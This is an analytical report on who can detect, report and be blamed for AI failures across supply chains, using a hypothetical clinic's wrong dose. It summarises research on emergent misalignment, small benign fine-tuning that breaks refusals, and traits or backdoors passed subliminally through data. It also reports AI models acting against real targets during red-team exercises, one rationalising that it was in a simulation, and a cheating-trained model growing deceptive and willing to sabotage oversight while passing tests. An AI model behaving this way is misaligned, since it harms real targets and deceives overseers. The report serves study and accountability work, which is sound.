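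Anthropic classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. They would not have happened without the connection to the internet. But the three models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. So the model also made some difference, although Anthropic notes that three incidents in three different exercises are not a controlled comparison.

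In September Anthropic also ran two newer models through a simulated copy of the PyPI exercise. The models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at what Anthropic called "concerning rates", and only after stating that the environment was simulated. The result is hard to interpret because this time the environment really was simulated. Few outsiders could attempt such an experiment, since they would need the test environment and access to models without the usual safeguards.

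Casar asked Anthropic in August to publish the logs, and complained in September that it hadn't. Anthropic had assured members of Congress that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents, and Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. He also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic had said that it couldn't release most transcripts without exposing the organisations affected, and had promised to publish one in redacted form. It was also arranging for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to see all the transcripts. If METR gets that access, at least one outsider will be able to test the company's account, though the public will have to trust METR's conclusions.

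A 2025 case looks more like the clinic's. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte 439,000 Australian dollars for a report on welfare compliance. Academics found that the report cited works that don't exist and misstated a court judgment. Deloitte later acknowledged limited use of generative AI, corrected the report and gave a partial refund. The corrected version described the tool as based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and running in the department's own account on Microsoft's cloud. Four organisations, including the customer, therefore had a part in the case.

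The academics could catch the errors because anyone can look up a reference, but finding the cause would be harder. GPT-4o may have invented the references because it had no way to search for real ones, or because of how Deloitte's staff worded their requests. In either case, a careful check before publication would have caught them. The public explanation is only that someone used AI. That may have been enough for the department, which got some of its money back.

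### Why the record favours integrated firms

A company that trains, hosts and tests its own models can search all its logs at once, and has had a strong reason to do so since July 2026. No one in the clinic's chain could run the same search, because no single firm has all the records. D would probably learn of a wrong dose there through a complaint, and might fix the prompt, apologise and tell nobody else.

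So the public record consists largely of failures at integrated firms, along with failures like Deloitte's that are obvious from the output alone. Incident counts can't show whether long chains fail more or less often, because failures in long chains may leave fewer traces.

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic also don't show exactly how long discovery would take in a split chain. They aren't necessarily a minimum, even though these companies had many advantages, because a deployer has users who may complain and an internal test doesn't. GPT-4o's users recognised flattery within days, but nobody in Philadelphia could have recognised an anonymous tip as the work of Claude. The clinic's patient is somewhere in between. They know that they were talking to an AI model, but may not know that the dose was wrong until they are ill, and perhaps not even then.

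The explanations deserve some caution too, because the company that gives the cause is usually the only one able to check it, and it has a reputation to protect. xAI blamed a prompt and then a piece of code, and Anthropic blamed hosting bugs, a misconfigured test and a gap in its instructions. All of these are easier to fix than a model's training, and less embarrassing. The explanations could still be right. OpenAI did blame training for GPT-4o's flattery, and even perfectly candid companies would probably report changed prompts and bugs more often, because they are easier to find than a fault in the weights.

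### Who must be told

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties, which fall on different firms. The first, in Article 55, covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

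This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for the first year. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, says the office's powers began on August 2, 2026 and range from requesting information to imposing fines. About three weeks later, the Commission sent requests for information to several developers. It has also been looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

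Article 73, the Act's other reporting duty, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as parts of regulated products. The duty falls on the "provider", here meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. That could well be clinic D, the deployer. The provider must report once it has established that the system caused the incident, or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and generally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. An organisation that uses somebody else's high-risk system must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

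Article 73 has little to apply to for now, because an amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. If D's assistant counts as a medical device, reports of injuries will in any case go through the separate rules for medical devices.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers, for example, deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously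 injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. One false tip in a spam folder doesn't qualify, and the known facts of the Medicare breach don't seem to either. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

The White House's demand is broader and vaguer. On October 9, 2026, the day Anthropic published its report, the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It told Anthropic to inform both the affected organisations and the public. Curi and colleagues, who printed the statement in full, noted that it left out how the government would enforce the demand and what the penalties would be. Kahn called the demand the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies. The statement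 doesn't define an incident or set a deadline in days. The demand might not survive a court challenge, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may choose not to bring one.

### Duties that start with knowledge

The EU and California deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and "immediately" in the White House's demand can hardly mean anything else. In the 2026 cases, most of the delay came before the companies were aware of the incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the police tip and nine more to tell the police in Philadelphia. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and 29 more to send its email to Australia.

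A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident may give companies a slight incentive not to look for one. Anthropic's reviews led to a demand from the White House and critical letters from Congress, while a competitor that did not review its old logs would have had nothing to report. Requiring companies to search would address this more directly than shortening the deadline.

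In the clinic's chain, the reporting duties often don't fall on whoever knows about the incident. Article 55 and California's law apply to A, if its model is large enough, but A won't know about the wrong dose. The code of practice partly accounts for this by suggesting that developers check news reports and incident databases and give downstream firms and users a way to contact them. B and C will usually have no duty under either law. D may eventually have to report under Article 73 or the rules for medical devices. But to know whether it must, D has to judge whether the assistant probably caused the harm, and it may lack the evidence.

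Read literally, the White House's demand would require A to disclose incidents it has no way to discover. Eastland (2026) observes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that customers also shape a model's behaviour, and the task force's statement makes no allowance for this. The patient can report an incident but has no duty to do so. California's law requires the state to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, although a single wrong dose would fall well below its threshold.

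## Why does the visible failure not reveal the stage that caused it?

When the clinic's assistant gives a wrong dose, a mistake by A, B, C or D could have produced the same number, because all four shaped the answer. D's prompt is the natural place to look first because the number appears in D's chat window. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) describe this problem mathematically in *AI Supply Chains*.

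### The chain as a graph

They draw a supply chain as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a model or a dataset, and an arrow leads from one component to another made from it. A model's parents are the components whose arrows lead directly to it, and its ancestors are its parents and everything further back. The parents of B's tuned model are A's base model and B's pharmacy conversations, while A's pretraining text is an ancestor two steps back. Each component also has a function, h, which represents the procedure that produced it from its parents. For B's model, h is the fine-tuning.

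A chain is non-modular if a different set of functions could have produced a final component with the same behaviour. The final model's behaviour then isn't enough to identify the stage that caused a failure. For example, a base model with an outdated dosing table and sound fine-tuning might give the same wrong answers as a base model with the right table that was fine-tuned only on data about adults. Hopkins and colleagues compare such chains to a blended soup, in contrast to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined.

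Almost any calculation with more than one step meets this definition. It rules out only working backwards from the final behaviour alone, which is what D and the patient would have to do. Someone who has A's untuned model can still ask it the patient's question and see whether the dose was already wrong.

Hidden interactions between a component's ancestors make the problem worse. If an organisation knows those ancestors only up to m steps back, its accountability horizon is m, and it can't see interactions between ancestors further back. For example, the company that sold B the pharmacy conversations might have based them on the same medical websites that A used for pretraining. An outdated table on those websites would then have entered the model twice, and B, knowing only the two parents, would think that two independent sources agreed.

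Hopkins and colleagues call control dispersed when someone upstream can make a change that no adjustment downstream can reverse. If D used A's model through an API and an update made the model worse at arithmetic, D might find no prompt that brought back the old answers. This would count as dispersed control only if nothing else D could change would solve the problem, and adding a calculator tool might.

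In some cases there may be no faulty stage to find. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) imagines an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress, though each component did roughly what its maker intended. Neumann and Singh accept that an auditor can still pick out the parts of some chains, but they want audits to test the combination as well as the parts.

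### What gets lost along the way

D could ask its supplier for an explanation, and the supplier could ask its own supplier. Hopkins and colleagues studied how well this works for an employer that has to tell a rejected applicant why its hiring software scored them badly. The software relies on other firms' services to process CVs and recommendation letters. An explanation here is an estimate of how much the score would change if each feature of the application changed slightly. The employer can freely test only its own model, so it uses the chain rule from calculus to combine its own estimate with the ones its suppliers send. Every estimate contains some error because it comes from a limited number of test queries.

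For a straight chain of d models, they prove that the expected squared error at the end is no more than

C^(d−1) × E + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2)).

E is the error in the explanation from the model furthest upstream. C and K are constants that depend on how strongly the models react to their inputs and how noisy the estimates are. With invented values of C = 2, K = 1 and E = 1, the limit is 1 for a single model and 8 + 7 = 15 for a chain of four. If C is below 1, the limit levels off as the chain gets longer, so errors need not keep growing.

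They also simulated branching chains of small neural networks on artificial data, with 50 trials of 100 cases each. As chains got longer and wider, the combined explanation differed more from the one that could be computed with access to the whole chain. An applicant who followed it would have to change more about their application to get a different result. The networks were tiny and weren't language models, so the numbers don't apply to the clinic. But every supplier in the simulation was honest, and real ones may have reasons to be vague.

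The paper's experiment on fairness shows how an upstream choice can appear as a different kind of problem. It used photographs of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The model had to identify the type of bird without treating the backgrounds differently. The background stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. The researchers trained base models with unfairness penalties of varying strength, under three definitions of fairness, and then fine-tuned them with further penalties. They trained more than 10,000 models in total.

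Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness constraint, but a stronger upstream constraint limited the fine-tuned models to worse combinations of accuracy and fairness. The upstream choice mattered more than the downstream one. A customer would see only a somewhat inaccurate model and would have no reason to suspect a fairness penalty in another company's training run. Hopkins and colleagues stress that this isn't an argument against fairness, because they expect any upstream choice, including doing nothing, to have such effects. Their proof treats fine-tuning as a reweighting of the base model's existing features, but full fine-tuning can change more than that.

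### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A language model can fail in ways that seem unrelated to the flaw in its training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers, then gave it 44 unrelated prompts. A separate model counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted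 something illegal or unethical.

Training on wrong answers caused misalignment whatever the subject, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them. For health advice, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the training answers were wrong.

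To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that training on wrong answers strengthens a character who would give them, along with that character's other habits.

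The fault could lie with the fine-tuner, whose data set off the behaviour, or with the base developer, whose model was disposed to it. Fine-tuning on correct answers about the same subjects did no harm, so the fine-tuner's data made the difference, and a fine-tuner can check its data. But bad car advice contains nothing about robbing banks. If the explanation is right, the suggestion to rob banks came from the developer's pretraining. It isn't obvious what the developer should have done about it. Ordinary safety training seems to have offered little protection, since a version of GPT-4o without it became misaligned to a similar degree after the same fine-tuning.

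In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found evidence that both the starting model and the fine-tuning data influence misbehaviour in Qwen models. They scored the answers to each test question before any instruction training and again after harmful fine-tuning. On their two larger sets of questions, the average correlation between the two scores was about 0.3. The model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning also predicted between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in later scores. But different training data led to misbehaviour on different questions, a difference the starting model can't explain. These figures describe which questions went wrong, and a court could not use them to decide how much of the harm to assign to A.

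The same researchers also trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. Wang and colleagues likewise saw mild misalignment and some incoherence after training GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data. Checking that every answer is correct may therefore not be enough to protect a fine-tuner.

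The effect is also less stable than the early results suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 sound examples seemed to stop the model from misbehaving, even after the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misbehave again. They tested mainly one model and one dataset, so this doesn't overturn the earlier findings, but a fine-tuner could easily credit the content of its corrections for an improvement that came from their length.

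### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Rao and colleagues found little change in how their misaligned models handled openly harmful requests. A different side effect of fine-tuning does affect how models handle these requests, and it can occur even when the training data contains nothing objectionable. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) drew attention to this effect early on.

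In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how little fine-tuning data it takes to make a model give unsafe answers. They fine-tuned two open-weight models on ordinary instructions from a public dataset, then sent them harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of these requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
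|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama with 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama with about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |

Two versions of Llama had perfect safety scores before fine-tuning, but those scores were almost useless for predicting what would happen afterwards. The version with 256 extra safety examples even ended up worse than the original. A base developer could therefore publish an accurate, excellent safety result that stopped being true after a customer's first small training job.

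Training all the weights also cut Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after 100 examples, while LoRA barely changed it. The drop suggests that the training settings were rather harsh, and a careful firm might have noticed it and discarded the model. With LoRA and thousands of examples, the knowledge score fell much less but refusals still weakened, which is probably more worrying in practice.

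The fine-tuned models still seem to recognise harmful requests. When the researchers inserted the safe model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned one, they restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing over complying. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the last step, in which the model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal.

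Other researchers disagree about where the weakness lies. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts their explanations into two groups. Some researchers blame the model, because safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer or because models tend to drift back towards their pretraining. Others blame the data, because certain examples override safety training even though they look innocent. Guo and colleagues' results partly support both explanations. Examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety training usually did less damage than random ones, but more than half of the harmful requests still got unsafe answers. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that in audio models, harmless recordings selected for their closeness to harmful ones raised the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87 per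 cent. The main weakness depended on the design of the component that processes sound.

The base developer looks more responsible here than it did for bad advice. B's pharmacy conversations could be flawless, and screening them would not have prevented the loss. But B could have repeated the safety tests after fine-tuning, and its mistake would be failing to do so. A repair may need only a handful of examples. Researchers have warned about this since 2023, so by Thompson's standard ignorance is a poor excuse for a developer that sells fine-tuning without a warning or a fine-tuner that never retests.

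### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Retesting works only if the fine-tuner knows what to test for. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the lists. The student often came to prefer the teacher's animal.

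*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly alters the numbers it picks. When a student learns to imitate those numbers, its internal activity shifts in the same direction, which also represents loving owls in the student. In a model with a different internal organisation, the numbers would have no connection to owls.

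Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, that teacher and student don't strictly need a common base, although it helps a lot. In small Pythia models, 97 per cent of students that shared the teacher's base named the animal more readily than every comparison model did, with a median increase in probability of 35.3 percentage points. Among students with different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19 per cent did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

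Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw it disappear when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues observed it in a small model trained that way. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks, though the results varied oddly. In a summarising task, a preference for whales passed on almost perfectly, while one for giraffes did not pass on at all.

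A system prompt can switch a trait on and off, which makes the source of a failure hard to trace. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, keeping Qwen's standard system prompt in place. With that prompt, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9 per cent, not far above the 8.9 per cent measured before fine-tuning. A deployer that rewrote its prompt and saw such a behaviour vanish would reasonably blame the old prompt, even though that prompt had only brought out a trait that came from the teacher.

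Suppose the company that sold B its pharmacy conversations had generated them with a copy of A's model that carried a hidden habit. B could read every line and find nothing wrong, yet the habit could still pass to B's model because both copies started from A's. That shared base is A's only contribution to the failure, and it's hard to see what A should have done differently. The data company is the best candidate for blame if it knew about the habit or concealed which model it used. B could at least have asked which model generated the data, since a shared base is the main known risk factor.

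Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, and none shows a wrong dose passing from one model to another. But more serious things can travel this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work on the transfer of capabilities and backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour).

### Flaws that the developer has not noticed

A developer's own training can also introduce a fault that its tests miss. Wang and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks in a way that led it to cheat. The model scored zero for misalignment on their main test, yet it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. A customer who saw only that score would have had no warning of either change.

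The researchers also came across a fault in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request and used for internal evaluations. The model sometimes suggested suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. OpenAI had not known about this fault, which the researchers thought was probably a side effect of the training. Fine-tuning the model on harmless human-written data then made the behaviour worse.

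If OpenAI had supplied that model to another firm, the firm's harmless data would have increased a dangerous behaviour, and comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would have made the firm seem to be the cause. The firm would bear some responsibility if it skipped a safety test that would have caught the increase. But the model already showed the behaviour before the firm fine-tuned it, and only OpenAI had the records of the training that probably caused it. OpenAI could rightly reply that nobody can test for every fault in advance, but that is a better excuse for missing the fault than for leaving the firm to bear the consequences.

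## Can tests on inputs and outputs separate the model from the prompt?

The dose in D's chat window isn't enough to show which stage is faulty. Someone who can change one component of the assistant, keep the rest the same, and ask the question again can learn much more by checking whether the failure becomes rarer. This substitution test doesn't require looking inside the model.

### How to run the test

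The investigator first has to reproduce the failure, which may take more than one attempt. A language model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, then usually picks one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the clinic's assistant gets the dose wrong one time in five. If D repeats the patient's question once, it has an 80 per cent chance of seeing a correct answer, and may conclude that the patient misread the screen. If D repeats the question twenty times, it has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing the wrong dose at least once.

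The investigator then swaps a single component, for example by replacing D's system prompt with a neutral one. They run both versions many times and compare the rates of wrong doses. It's best to define a wrong dose before seeing any answers, and to alternate between the versions so that nothing else changes in the meantime. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared chatbots' websites with the APIs for the same models. They submitted each question to the websites and APIs within seconds of each other, in case a provider updated a model midway.

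The test applies to the patient's case only if it starts from the configuration the patient used, so somebody must have kept each of the following.

| Component | What to preserve | Who can swap it in the clinic's chain | Who can swap it on an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, before and after fine-tuning | B and C; D if C agrees to load another model | The provider; the deployer can choose among the versions on offer |
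| System prompt | The full text, including every layer | D | The deployer for its own layer, the provider for the rest |
| Retrieved text and tool results | The text that the model received that day | D | The deployer, or the provider if it runs the search |
| Sampling settings and hosting software | Temperature, compression and software version | C; D for any settings that C lets it change | The provider; the deployer for any settings it can change |
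| Conversation | The patient's exact words and any earlier messages | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy |

Temperature controls how readily the model picks less likely words. The model's version can be hard to identify because, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, companies make many updates without announcing them.

Retrieved text is easy to overlook. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 patients' health questions three times each with web search on. Of the webpages cited in either of two answers to the same question, obtained in the same way, only about 17 or 18 per cent were cited in both. An investigator who lets the assistant search again is therefore probably testing it on different text.

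A source can also disappear. On October 20, 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data, and one poll aggregator removed 17 of the firm's polls. AI answers about 15 races in the US midterm elections had already used the firm's figures, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026). Anyone who repeated those questions later might have got a sound answer from the same model with the same prompt, and wrongly credited the provider with a fix.

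Testers can't always keep everything else fixed. Neumann and Singh note that some components run only when an earlier one produces a certain result, so swapping one can change which others run. Pu and colleagues had a similar problem with ChatGPT Health, a mode for health questions. They selected it by hand for 50 questions, but it didn't start for eight of them, all about somebody else's health. A parent asking about a child's dose could therefore reach a different system from a patient asking about their own.

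Neumann and Singh also observe that what looks like one component from outside may be several. A customer who switches to another model on an API may also be changing the provider's filters and hidden instructions. The test then measures the combined effect of these changes.

### The clinic's wrong dose in numbers

Suppose an investigator asks the patient's question many times in each of four configurations. The table gives the percentage of answers with a wrong dose. The figures are invented.

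| | Neutral prompt | Clinic's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A's base model | 1 | 2 |
| B's fine-tuned model | 3 | 20 |

Testing every combination like this is called a factorial design. The fine-tuning alone adds 2 percentage points to the error rate, and the clinic's prompt alone adds 1. If the two effects added up, the live assistant would be wrong 4 per cent of the time, but it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The remaining 16 points (20 − 3 − 2 + 1) are the interaction, an effect that appears only when both changes are present. For example, B's examples might lead the model to answer as if the patient were an adult, while D's request for short answers stops it from asking the patient's age.

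B and D could each have tested their own work and found little wrong. B would have seen a rate of 3 per cent with a neutral prompt. D would have seen 2 per cent if it had tried its prompt on the base model.

The investigator could divide the increase between the firms using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a joint gain among the players of a game. This means adding the changes one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one raises the failure rate.

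| Order | Added by fine-tuning | Added by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then prompt | 2 (from 1 to 3) | 17 (from 3 to 20) |
| Prompt, then fine-tuning | 18 (from 2 to 20) | 1 (from 1 to 2) |
| Average (Shapley share) | 10 | 9 |

The shares add up to 19 points, the full rise from 1 to 20 per cent. With two changes, the method gives each one its separate effect plus half the interaction (2 + 8 and 1 + 8). Splitting the interaction equally is a convention that doesn't reflect which firm could have foreseen the problem or fixed it more cheaply.

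The shares also depend on which prompt counts as neutral. If the neutral prompt told the model to ask every patient's age, the failure rates in that column might fall, and D's share would change even though D had done nothing differently. A's share is even harder to measure, because testing whether another base model would have done better with B's examples requires repeating the fine-tuning with B's training data.

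A court is more likely to ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular firm's contribution. Out of 100 answers, the live assistant gets 20 wrong. With a neutral prompt, it would get about 3 wrong. Even if all 3 were among the original 20, the neutral prompt would have prevented the other 17, so it prevents at least 85 per cent of the failures. Removing the fine-tuning would lower the error rate to 2 per cent and prevent at least 90 per cent of the failures.

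Both figures are well above 50 per cent. If the test is whether a change was more likely than not necessary for the harm, the patient could meet it against both B and D. The percentages add up to far more than 100 because most of the failures needed both changes. Each firm could truthfully say that the other caused those failures, but this would be a weak defence because it could have prevented them itself.

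### How many runs are enough

The observed rates will vary by chance. To compare two true failure rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 comes from the common choices of a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With these choices, the test would report a difference 5 per cent of the time if the versions were the same, and would detect a real difference of the stated size 80 per cent of the time.

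| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 3% | About 50 |
| 3% and 1% | About 770 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |
| 3% and 2% | About 3,800 |

D could therefore show in an afternoon that its prompt matters, with about 100 runs in total. Detecting the 16-point interaction would take about 70 runs in each of the four configurations. (The formula is only approximate when the expected number of failures is this small.)

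Showing which firm has the larger share is much harder. The Shapley shares of 10 and 9 differ by one point, the same as the difference between the rates for the fine-tuned model alone (3 per cent) and the prompt alone (2 per cent). After 100 runs of each configuration, an expert could say with some confidence that both changes mattered, but would have no good basis for saying that B contributed more than D. Finding that out would take about 3,800 runs each of the fine-tuned model alone and the prompt alone.

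At that scale, mistakes in marking the answers matter too. Wang and colleagues used a language model to help score answers. They checked 1,280 of them by hand and agreed with the automatic result 98.7 per cent of the time, but a 1.3 per cent error rate could still obscure a difference of one percentage point. An investigator who tries many swaps also has to allow for chance results, since 20 swaps that have no effect would on average produce one "significant" difference. Wang and colleagues corrected for this across their 63 comparisons.

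Repeating one question, even thousands of times, also shows only how the assistant handles that question. To make a claim about how it handles questions about children's doses in general, the investigator would need to ask about many children and medicines.

Even a very large test leaves some doubt about whether D's prompt was necessary for the wrong answer the patient got. At least 85 per cent of failures in that configuration needed the prompt, so this one probably did too. But it could be an exception, and the wording of the answer will often look the same either way. Saving the random numbers that C's software used wouldn't settle it. C might be able to replay the original answer with them, but under another prompt the same numbers would select from different probabilities, and the result would be one more sample. The doubt nearly vanishes only when the rates are extreme, for instance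 if the assistant is always wrong with the prompt and never without it.

### Interactions in published tests

Real studies have found interactions large enough to reverse an effect. Pu and colleagues put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through both the ChatGPT website and OpenAI's API, asking each question three times in each combination. The 600 answers had the same two-by-two layout as the clinic example. Among other things, they measured how often an answer invited the user to continue, by asking for more information or offering to do more.

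| | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 70.7% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 67.3% |

Moving from the API to the website raised the rate by 27.3 points for GPT-5.3 and lowered it by 31.4 points for GPT-5.4. The website's Shapley share of the change from GPT-5.3 on the API to GPT-5.4 on the website would be the average of these two effects, about −2 points. Reporting only that share would make the website appear to have little effect, so it is better to publish all four rates than the shares alone.

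The rows also differ in more than the model, because the researchers used GPT-5.4 with web search and extended reasoning and GPT-5.3 without either. On the API, both models had an empty system prompt, while the website added instructions the researchers couldn't see, so their "website" is the kind of bundle Neumann and Singh describe. Medical content varied less than style and manner.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the parts of such a bundle. They gave the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five times through the website and five times through the API. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, moving from the API to the website lowered accuracy about as much as going back from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.3. The researchers then added system prompts that people had circulated as the companies' own, and separately varied the temperature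 and the amount of reasoning. These changes affected some results but didn't reliably close the gap.

An outdated prompt, a filter, or a slightly different model could explain the remaining gap. Wang and colleagues matched the versions as closely as they could from public documents, but they couldn't confirm that a website and an API ran identical weights, so they don't attribute the gap to any one layer. A deployer that tests a hosted model from outside would face the same limit.

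The direction of the gap is also hard to predict. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through APIs than through chat websites, although one might expect the websites to have stronger safety restrictions.

The clinic would need a study that combines a fine-tuned model with a deployer's prompt, and none of these does. Nief and colleagues' model comes closer, since its stated love of wolves appeared strongly only when both the fine-tuning and the standard system prompt were present. Neumann and colleagues varied model and prompt together and found that the prompt's effect depended heavily on the model, so a test of D's prompt on one model is weak evidence about another.

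### The election-chatbot dispute

A swap of this kind was central to a dispute in autumn 2026 about chatbots' answers to voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test commissioned by Innovating for the Public Good, the US nonprofit that had reported on the fake polls. Researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of faulty answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

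Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, the API. Anthropic was suggesting that the testers had used a different configuration from the one voters use, but the nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude website and apps start every conversation with a system prompt that supplies up-to-date information, and updates to it do not apply to the API. Web search may matter even more, because a model that doesn't search relies on what it learned in training, which may predate this year's deadlines. In Anthropic's own tests with more than 600 questions about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95 per cent. If the API runs searched less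 often, that could explain many outdated answers.

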